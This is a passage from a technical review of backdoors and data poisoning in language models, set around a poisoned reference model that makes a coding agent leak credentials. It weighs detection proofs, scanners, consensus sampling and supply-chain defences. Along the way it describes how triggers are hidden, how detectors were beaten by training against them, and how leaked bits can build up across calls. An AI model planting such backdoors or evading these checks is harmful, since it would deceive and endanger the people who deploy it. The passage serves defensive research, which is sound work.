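|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Random features | Networks with one hidden layer | All weights | Hardness of lattice problems or sparse PCA |
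| Obfuscated program | Language models, if honest developers obfuscate theirs too | All weights | One-way functions, obfuscation, a way to hide a key in text |
| Random first layer | Some deep feedforward networks | All weights, with unlimited computing power | None |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes the obfuscated construction. The supplier converts a language model into a logic circuit and adds a malicious model that takes over when the prompt contains a secret key, hidden for example in a pattern of typos. The supplier then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Obfuscating the circuit means rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another obfuscated circuit with the same behavior.

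The proof compares this network with an honest one obfuscated the same way. Developers of open-weight models don't obfuscate their models like this, so an obfuscated network would look suspicious. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They point out that a second language model could defeat the typo scheme by correcting the prompt, although they expect attackers to find ways around such fixes.

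*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee against detection. It covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m. The distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power would not help a defender much. But this backdoor lets the supplier find very different inputs that give almost the same output, which is a different ability from making an agent run a command. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier lattice-based construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. An attacker without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides.

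Other work is moving closer to real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse-PCA approach to pretrained classifiers with many layers. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), one proof for pretrained weights has a gap in practice because it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, rather than with the original itself. The same paper describes transformer language models with cryptographic code built into their weights. No efficient attack can bring out the hidden behavior, even with access to the weights, but a defender might still notice that something is hidden there.

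### When detection is provably possible

A defender has a better chance when judging one input at a time, while the model is running. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this task as a game over functions that output yes or no in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

1. The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
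3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share γ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best success rate is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(γ · VC). Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of answers, and Θ omits a constant factor. The defender therefore succeeds reliably when γ is much smaller than 1/VC.

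A backdoor is easier to catch when it changes fewer answers. The defender repeatedly collects a small sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from each sample, and takes a majority vote of these functions on the current input. A small sample is unlikely to include any altered answers, so the learned functions mostly behave like the original. If most of them disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. A backdoor that changes more answers is more likely to contaminate the samples.

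This method can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They also prove that, if one-way functions and obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for general logic circuits of moderate size. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, there is a very fast defense. A backdoor that affects few inputs must be at the end of a long branch, so the defender only has to check the length of the branch that the input follows.

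For the company, the most doubtful assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues note that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the game allowed this. Large neural networks also have an enormous VC dimension, so the general theorem covers only changes in behavior that appear extremely rarely. This kind of defense can stop a coding agent from acting on a suspicious task, but it can't certify that a reference is clean before training begins.

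### Detectors tested on language models

Several recent detectors are meant to find backdoors in a model before deployment. The table gives their results on ordinary backdoors, which were not designed to evade them.

| Method | Behavior known in advance? | Poisoned models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, fixed outputs | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Trigger reconstruction, insecure code | No | Most of 6 | Not measured separately |
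| Weight comparison | No | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Single-token look-up | Yes | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many other tokens also worked |

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed the trigger reconstruction method, which relies on the fact that fine-tuned models tend to memorize poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 different settings. The outputs often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tests each one for three signs of a trigger: the model gives the phrase little attention weight when processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the phrase.

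*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. It focuses on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, especially if the attacker trains the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. It also assumes that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which is not true of the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted through technical prose in pretraining data.

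An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT gives the model a clean prompt plus the first token of a possible target. A backdoored model tends to complete the whole target whatever the prompt, while an ordinary continuation varies with the prompt. This method is better suited to finding a fixed sentence than insecure code that takes a different form each time. AI News reports that Microsoft's scanner outperformed both BAIT and another method, ICLScan, which required knowledge of the target behavior.

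*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a weight comparison method that never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and ranks each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. This ranking is almost useless by itself, because unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. After this comparison, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

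Those models had only about 360 million parameters. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US research program on backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex models. The method also needs a base model without the backdoor. If the adversary poisoned the pretraining data, the base and fine-tuned models both contain the poison, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence.

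A defender who knows the behavior but has no trusted base can try candidate triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each case, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. They had added the real trigger to the candidates, so this tested whether a defender could recognize the trigger rather than come up with it. With two-token triggers, the same vocabulary would give 576 million candidates.

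Some models changed their answers in response to almost any token. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of random tokens had this effect, so the real trigger's top ranking was weak evidence that it was the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most such false positives by measuring how strongly each token suppressed the network's sensitivity to its own parameters. Their gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and kept returning generic phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests.

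Triggers based on meaning are harder to pin down. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer what triggers a known behavior by examining the model's internal activations. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with a less exact goal. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B model released by other researchers, its top-ranked cluster of phrases was close to the trigger, although none of the phrases set off the behavior. Such a ranking might be enough to help an auditor decide where to look.

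### Probes and run-time screening

Other detectors look for the trigger while the model is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, detected imminent bad behavior in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several methods exceeded 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. Activation-based methods had more difficulty when the model had to infer the trigger from a user's biography.

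Backdoors from pretraining may be harder for probes to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers planted a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal for the switch was already present. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that if such backdoors use the model's normal components, detectors that look for unusual activations may miss them.

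A detector with high accuracy is also less useful when triggers are rare. *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for suspiciously confident output, reports an average detection rate above 98% and a false-positive rate below 8% in most cases. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false-positive rate of 8% gives about 800 false alarms for each real detection. *LoRAScan* (2026) found that ConfGuard worked well when the planted behavior was a refusal, but poorly when it was negative sentiment or compliance with harmful requests, because refusals use more predictable wording. LoRAScan's own detector correctly classified 98.5% of backdoored prompts and 96.6% of clean ones, which would still give about 350 false alarms per detection at the same trigger frequency.

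### Weighing the proofs against the detectors

The impossibility proofs and the detection results mostly concern different attackers. The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who only posts text on the web can plant only what ordinary training will learn from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this restriction favors the defender, because a network can't pick up a trigger check from poisoned data if the check is hard to learn, and a defender with the weights can reconstruct any check the network can learn this way. The proofs are therefore a greater concern for a company that downloads a finished model than for one that trains its own reference on public text.

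However, a supplier doesn't need cryptography to evade a detector whose design is public. Khilar tested this by attacking the weight comparison method. One attack trained the backdoor only into layers that the method doesn't read and made unrelated changes to the layers it does read. The method didn't identify the trigger in any of the 16 models built this way. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where the unrelated changes were random noise. Another attack added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty. Detection failed on both backdoors tested at every penalty strength, and neither attack success nor ordinary accuracy fell. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes earlier work that also defeated activation-based detectors by training against them.

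Training a backdoor to evade detection can make it less effective or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, which should remove some of the traces that detectors use. Under this constraint, backdoors that trigger negative sentiment usually still worked in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that trigger compliance with harmful requests mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. An 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability.

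Most of these tests used backdoors that produce the bad behavior often once the trigger is present. This is a more basic problem for regularized optimization, because an adversary who expects later training to reward the behavior can plant it at a much lower rate. If the reference leaks in only one triggered task in a thousand, a test that tries the correct trigger on 150 prompts has an 86% chance of finding no leak. The signs Microsoft's scanner uses would probably be weak too, since such a trigger barely changes the output. Direct scoring could still reveal the difference if the tester had guessed both the trigger and the harmful command.

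How much a clean scan should lower suspicion therefore depends on the likely attacker. Suppose 1% of the models the company might download are poisoned. If the scanner catches 36 in 41 of them, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is poisoned to about 0.12%. If the attackers have trained their models to pass the scan, the chance stays at 1%. The scan doesn't give the company an upper limit on ε in either case.

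## Combining several references so that one poisoned model cannot decide

The company could take several models from different suppliers and act only on outputs that enough of them support, instead of relying on tests of a single model. It would still have to trust that enough of the models are sound in each situation, but it would not need to know which ones. How much this protects the company depends on how it combines the models' probabilities, and the most familiar methods protect it poorly.

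### Five rules applied to three models

Suppose each of three models can either leak the credentials or write an honest fix. Two of them assign the leak a probability of 10⁻¹². The third, which an adversary has poisoned, assigns it 0.5. The table shows the leak's probability under five rules for combining the models, before and after rescaling so that the two outputs' probabilities sum to 1. The last column gives the optimal policy's leak rate when the combined policy is the reference for an ordinary KL penalty, with β = 0.04 and a reward that is 1 higher for the leak than for the honest fix.

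| Rule | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Leak rate after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.17 | 0.17 | over 99.99% |
| Geometric mean | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% |
| Harmonic mean | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 13% |
| Median | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 7% |
| Minimum | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 13% |

The average keeps a third of the planted probability. The geometric mean reduces it by a factor of 50 million, but at this β the optimizer multiplies the odds of a leak by exp(25), or about 72 billion. The poisoned model makes little difference under the median and the minimum. Their leak rates of 7% and 13% come mainly from the weak penalty, since three clean references would also give 7%.

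The minimum can fail if an adversary also makes the honest fix improbable. If the poisoned model gives the honest fix a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and the leak nearly 1, the minimum is 10⁻¹² for the leak and 10⁻¹⁵ for the fix. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the leak 99.9% of the total. The median is unaffected because two of the three models still strongly favor the fix. The minimum is safe against this attack only if the system skips the rescaling and returns nothing with the leftover probability, which is called abstention.

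### What several KL penalties add up to

A developer with several references might simply add a KL penalty for each one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what this does. The paper's aim is to draw on more varied models, not to defend against an adversary, but its formulas apply to both. For reverse KL, with weights αᵢ that sum to 1,

Σ αᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ) = KL(π‖π_geo) + a constant,

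where π_geo(y) is proportional to the product of the references' probabilities πᵢ(y), each raised to the power αᵢ. This follows from writing out the logarithms, because a weighted sum of the terms ln πᵢ(y) is the logarithm of that product. Several reverse-KL penalties therefore have the same effect as one penalty toward the weighted geometric mean.

With two possible outputs, the geometric mean's log-odds are the average of the references' log-odds. In the example these are −27.6, −27.6 and 0, which average to −18.4. The reward adds 25, which raises the log-odds of a leak to 6.6, so the trained model almost always leaks. With one poisoned model of this kind, the company would need eleven references in total to bring the leak rate below one half. It would need more if the poisoned model's log-odds were well above 0.

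Forward-KL penalties toward several references add up to a single penalty toward their average. They are a poor defense even when every reference is clean, because forward KL penalizes a policy for dropping outputs the references produce but hardly penalizes it for adding outputs they don't. If the references almost never leak, a policy that leaks with probability p gains p · Δr in reward and incurs a penalty of about −β · ln(1 − p). Reward minus penalty is highest at p = 1 − β/Δr, which is 96% for β = 0.04 and Δr = 1. Adding the poisoned model raises this only to 97%.

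Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about security in *Defense via Consensus*: KL penalties pool the references' probabilities, so no single reference can block a token. If one of two references makes a token ten times as likely and the other leaves its probability unchanged, the token becomes 5.5 times as likely under the average and at least 3.2 times as likely under the geometric mean.

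The harmonic mean in the table comes from an earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024), who optimized an approximation because they had no exact solution for several reverse-KL penalties. In the example, their approximation happens to resist poisoning far better than the exact solution. But like the minimum, it is weak against an adversary that suppresses the honest fix.

### Consensus sampling

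Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution over whole outputs, so Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling, a practical algorithm meant to keep most of the median's protection. It only requires drawing outputs from each model and computing their probabilities. The user chooses s, the number of the k models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows.

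1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise, discard y and start another round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

With s = 2, the algorithm in the example draws the leak with probability 0.17 in each round and then accepts it with probability 6 × 10⁻¹². It draws the honest fix with probability 0.83 and accepts it with probability 0.9. Over five rounds, it abstains 0.1% of the time and leaks with probability at most 5 × 10⁻¹². If the poisoned model suppresses the honest fix as before, abstention rises to about 3%, but the upper limit on the probability of a leak stays the same.

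The safety proof is short. In a given round, the algorithm draws y with a probability equal to the average of all k values. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning y in that round is the average of its s smallest probabilities. These s values cannot add up to more than the probabilities that any other choice of s models gives to y, including the s models with the lowest total probability of harm. Summing over the harmful set shows that the chance of harm in one round is at most the average ε of the s safest models. Over R rounds it is at most R times that:

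P(harm) ≤ R · (average ε of the s safest models).

This bound holds for every harmful set at once, so nobody has to define harm in advance. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do, even if their suppliers cooperate. The bound guarantees little if fewer than s models are safe. For example, if two poisoned models each assign the leak a probability of 0.5, the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.25, and a single round leaks a quarter of the time.

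The drawback of this guarantee is that the algorithm may abstain. Let Z be the total, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round returns an output with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. When more than half of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on this probability that depends on overlap. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any model in the group gives each output. For three models with s = 2, if the two safe models overlap by 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 and the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average ε.

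Kalai and colleagues prove that, for the least favorable choice of s models, any other rule must either abstain more often or have a weaker guarantee.

They also point out that an adversary would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to trigger a harmful answer. The method helps less with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

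### Tests on bit strings and images

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, both with three sources and s = 2. In one, the sources produced 64-bit strings. One safe source was uniform, and the other set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source hid a secret of up to 16 bits at positions known to the attacker. Consensus sampling does little to suppress a one-bit secret, because about half of all safe strings contain it by chance, but it strongly suppresses a 16-bit secret, which appears in only about one safe string in 65,000. By the formula above, abstention in the 16-bit case should be about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

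The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, the unsafe source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in an ordinary-looking image, and a decoder could recover it every time. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did.

| Rounds (R) | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
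|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With 30 prompts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The test was also very easy, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas three coding models from different companies would overlap far less. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made that image stand out.

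### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but stores the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum.

The risk bound gains an extra term, (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ, where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But if Z is one in a billion, a hundred rounds will almost always all fail, and the last step will choose nearly every answer. With three models and s = 2, that step picks the shortlisted output with the highest probability under any single model, so a planted output that reaches the shortlist is likely to be chosen.

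The paper tested both methods on simulated groups of models. The safe models' probabilities came from the outputs of three Qwen models, and the unsafe models' probabilities were altered versions of those.

| Setting | Method | Answers from safe models | Answers from unsafe models | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Minority unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
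| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version is more reliable when it answers, but in both settings the total share of answers from unsafe models roughly doubles. This is probably a bad trade for the coding agent, because a leak is much worse than an unanswered task. The figures are also hard to interpret because they show which model produced an answer, not whether the answer was harmful, and consensus sampling is meant to accept an unsafe model's output when the safe models would have been likely to write the same thing.

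### Agreement at every token

Narang and colleagues compare models one token at a time, which avoids most abstention. They consider a developer who buys training data from several sources, any of which might be poisoned. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each dataset, uses the copies together to generate new answers to the training prompts, and trains a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

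They tested two main rules for combining the copies' token probabilities. The first takes the lowest probability that any copy gives each token, then rescales the results to sum to one. The second compares each copy with the base model. If every copy moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability.

In one experiment, two datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model, trained with the minimum rule, ended 94% of its 320 answers with a joke and never used either word. Consensus sampling over whole answers abstained on all 64 requests. In another experiment, four copies learned to classify users' requests, and up to three also learned to give bad medical advice. The model trained with the base-relative rule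 classified 86–88% of requests correctly, up from 66% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5–5% of its medical answers.

The good result with three bad copies out of four depends on the base model. One copy that differs from the others is enough to restore the base model's behavior, which was sound in these experiments. But all the copies and the final model start from that base. If an adversary had poisoned it, all the copies would probably share the planted behavior, and either rule would preserve it.

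Requiring unanimity can also remove useful behavior. When one of four datasets lacked the jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. A quorum rule that uses the third-highest probability for each token produced 104. With the same quorum rule, bad medical advice appeared in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers when there were one, two and three bad copies, respectively.

Token-level rules also give a weaker guarantee than their vetoes suggest. The minimum rule rescales the probabilities at each token by dividing by the models' overlap there, and these factors multiply over the output. If the overlap is 99% at every token, an output of 1,000 tokens can become up to 23,000 times as likely as it was under the safest model. At 95%, the factor is about 10²², which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Consensus sampling handles the same disagreement by abstaining, which avoids this possible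 increase in risk.

### An imitator that takes the minimum and asks for help

The same idea can apply to the candidate models inside one imitator. As the earlier theorem showed, an ideal Bayesian imitator of the company's engineers always assigns some probability to behavior that they would never show. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a pessimistic imitator that avoids this by acting only where its plausible models agree.

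The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator picks each action with the smallest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

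Suppose the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set. The imitator's own probability for an action is a minimum over a set that includes the truth, so it cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability, d. With probability θ the demonstrator acts instead and picks that action with probability d. Adding the two gives

P(action) ≤ d + θ · d = (1 + θ) · d.

An action that the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero. The factors multiply over many steps, so a hundred steps with θ = 0.01 can make a sequence of actions up to 2.7 times as likely. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% when w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁹.

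The imitator asks for help less and less often, because the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. But with two actions and the same w and α, the proven limit on that sum is about 5 × 10³⁴, which is too large to be informative about any realistic period. Results were more encouraging in a small simulation, where an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's demanding clients. It asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

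In their later work on KL regularization, Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference policy. It never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Keeping the first divergence within a given limit therefore keeps the second within it too, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee. The optimizer must also be allowed to decline to act, because the plausible models may agree on almost nothing.

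Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large language model. The natural substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that it covers every relevant explanation of the data. The proofs also require the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models.

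The minimum protects against a bad candidate model, but not against poisoned records that every candidate has to fit. If an adversary slips leaks into the engineers' records, the demonstrator in the proof is the process that wrote those records, leaks included. After enough poisoned examples, models that predict an honest fix after the trigger lose their weight and drop out of the plausible set.

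### Optimizing over a consensus distribution

Consensus sampling by itself only imitates. The company also wants a high score, so it could use the consensus sampler as the base distribution for a quantilizer. Joining Taylor's bound to the one by Kalai and colleagues gives a limit for this combination. It is an inference from two separate proofs and not a published result. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as under its base distribution, so

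P(harm) ≤ (R/q) · (average ε of the s safest models).

Here abstention counts as an action and ranks last. In the three-model example, with R = 5 and q = 0.01, the limit is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas a quantilizer using only the poisoned model would leak every time.

In principle, the trainer could also use a KL penalty toward the consensus distribution. This distribution gives each output a probability equal to the average of the s smallest model probabilities, divided by Z. Since Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, the trainer can leave it out of the penalty without changing the optimum. But the trainer needs k frozen models to compute the penalty, and some developers already find one too demanding to run. The penalty's exponential factor also remains. With Δr = 1, the optimal policy in the example would leak about 3 times in 100 million at β = 0.1, but 9% of the time at β = 0.04.

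Alternatively, the company could optimize three agents separately and run consensus sampling on the results. If each agent were a quantilizer with its own reference, the formula would give the same limit. But in practice, training all three on the same faulty reward would push them toward the same high-scoring outputs. If the reward gives leaks high scores, even agents that started from clean references could converge on leaking.

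### Models that fail together

All these guarantees hold only if enough of the models are safe in the same situation. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of carrying a certain backdoor. If the chances are independent, at least two carry it 2.8% of the time. If all three trained on the same web pages and either all or none picked it up, at least two carry it 10% of the time, so using three models is no safer than using one. A fixed number of poisoned documents can affect models of very different sizes, so one set of pages could plausibly affect models from several developers at once.

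Models from different developers can make the same mistakes even when none of them has been poisoned. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families the same questions and measured how often their unanimous answers were right. The rate was 99.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70.2% on the broader exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Agreement between model families is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, although the study measured ordinary errors rather than planted behavior.

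The company therefore needs to know where its models came from. Three fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model can all carry the same backdoor if it survives fine-tuning, and models distilled from one teacher may share its faults. Narang and colleagues also warn that a single actor could pose as several sources and so create the agreement that the method relies on. They have not tested sources that know the consensus rule and adapt their data to it.

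### Long outputs and repeated calls

Even safe models may have very little overlap when outputs are long. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023) that found very little overlap between models trained in the same way. If two models differ slightly at each token, their probabilities for a whole patch can differ by many orders of magnitude. Overlap may shrink less than multiplying token overlaps suggests, because a good model tends to continue the style of the preceding text. For example, a model that rarely uses a certain punctuation convention may still follow it once the text has begun that way.

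Relaxing the rule can help when overlap is low. Kalai and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capping it at 1. It abstains much less, but the limit on harm also grows by a factor of 2ᴸ. A safer option is to ask for yes-or-no decisions or other tightly specified answers, where overlap is naturally high. The company could let one model write the patch and use consensus only to approve each command, but the guarantee would then cover the approvals and not the patch.

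Splitting the work this way also requires many more calls, and the guarantee applies to each call separately. If the safest models approve a harmful command with probability 10⁻⁶ and R = 5, the limit per call is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Over 10,000 commands, the limit on the chance of at least one harmful approval is about 5%.

Leaked information can also accumulate across calls. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models' influence on one answer is equivalent to choosing one of R outputs drawn from the safe models or abstaining. That choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits for R = 5. At that rate, the bound would not rule out leaking a 256-bit access key over 100 calls, even if every answer looked like something a safe model might have written.

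## Securing, repairing or replacing the reference

Consensus methods need several models, and a company may be able to run only one. It can still try to restore the guarantee's first premise, that the reference rarely does harm, by keeping poison out of the model, cleaning a model that may contain some, or using a different model as the reference. It can also keep the same reference and change the reward function or the training environment so that a planted action earns less reward.

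### Filtering data and recording its origin

A developer who trains its own reference can filter the training data first. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reviews such filters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Many of them look for outliers, examples that a network represents differently from the rest. They work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Most of the backdoor defenses in the review were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

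The poisoned share of a language model's training data can be tiny. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. If a filter removed 90% of them, the counting formula used earlier suggests that the remaining 25 could still make the coding agent leak more than half the time at β = 0.1. An adversary who expects the filter can also post ten times as many documents.

Another filter in NIST's review adds each example to the training set and drops it if the model's accuracy falls. It would probably have kept the altered reasoning data that Chaudhari and colleagues built, because that data raised benchmark scores.

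Records of where data came from narrow down who could have planted a harmful document, though they don't show whether a document is harmful. They are most useful after an attack. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehavior to the training examples that caused it. A company with good records could then find out who supplied those examples and which other models were trained on data from the same source.

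### What a signature proves

A company that downloads a finished model can at least check that the file is exactly the one the publisher released. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and signs it with a private key. The company recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. A match doesn't show that the model is clean, because the publisher may have signed weights that already contained a backdoor.

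An honest publisher can sign a poisoned model without knowing it. In the pipeline that Hu and colleagues tested, the poison came from web text, and the developer used only clean data afterwards.

Cyber agencies from eight countries make the same point in joint guidance revised in March 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models behave as expected. The full text, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), warns that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. It also reports that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but names no case.

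The guidance recommends several measures that go further than a signature. One is a reproducible build, in which the developer releases a model's components with instructions, and the user rebuilds the model and compares hashes. This would expose a supplier who had secretly trained a backdoor into the model, but the rebuilt model would still contain any poison from the listed data. For a large language model, rebuilding also means repeating the pretraining, which few customers could afford.

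Keeping a registry of approved model versions is much cheaper. A company with only one set of weights has no clean copy to compare it with, and a registry partly solves this problem. When a new version arrives, the company can compute the probability that both it and an older version assign to known harmful commands, then investigate any large rise. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the older version shares, and NCSC-NZ gives a similar warning about poisoned test data.

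These measures make poisoning harder but do not quantify ε. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

### Repair by further training

If the model may already be poisoned, the company can try to clean it. The joint guidance suggests fine-tuning, compression and pruning (removing some of a network's weights or neurons), but warns that these often reduce performance. Compression is risky because Egashira and colleagues built models that became harmful only when compressed. A company that compresses a suspect model should test the compressed version.

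Clean fine-tuning requires only clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, but its results are uneven. In one of Zhan and colleagues' models, it left an attack success rate of 20%, which further training on unfamiliar sessions lowered to 2%. That would be a big improvement for a model that a company deploys as it is, but it is still far too high for a reference policy. The table gives the optimal policy's leak rate on triggered tasks, using the original rewards of 0.6 and 1.

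| Leak probability after repair | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 53% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.005% | 2.2% |

A test on 100 triggered prompts would usually find no leaks in either of the last two cases. Researchers normally judge a repair by the attack success rate in tests of about this size, so a repair that looks complete may leave enough harmful behavior for an optimizer to amplify. A better check is to measure the probability that the repaired reference assigns to known harmful commands.

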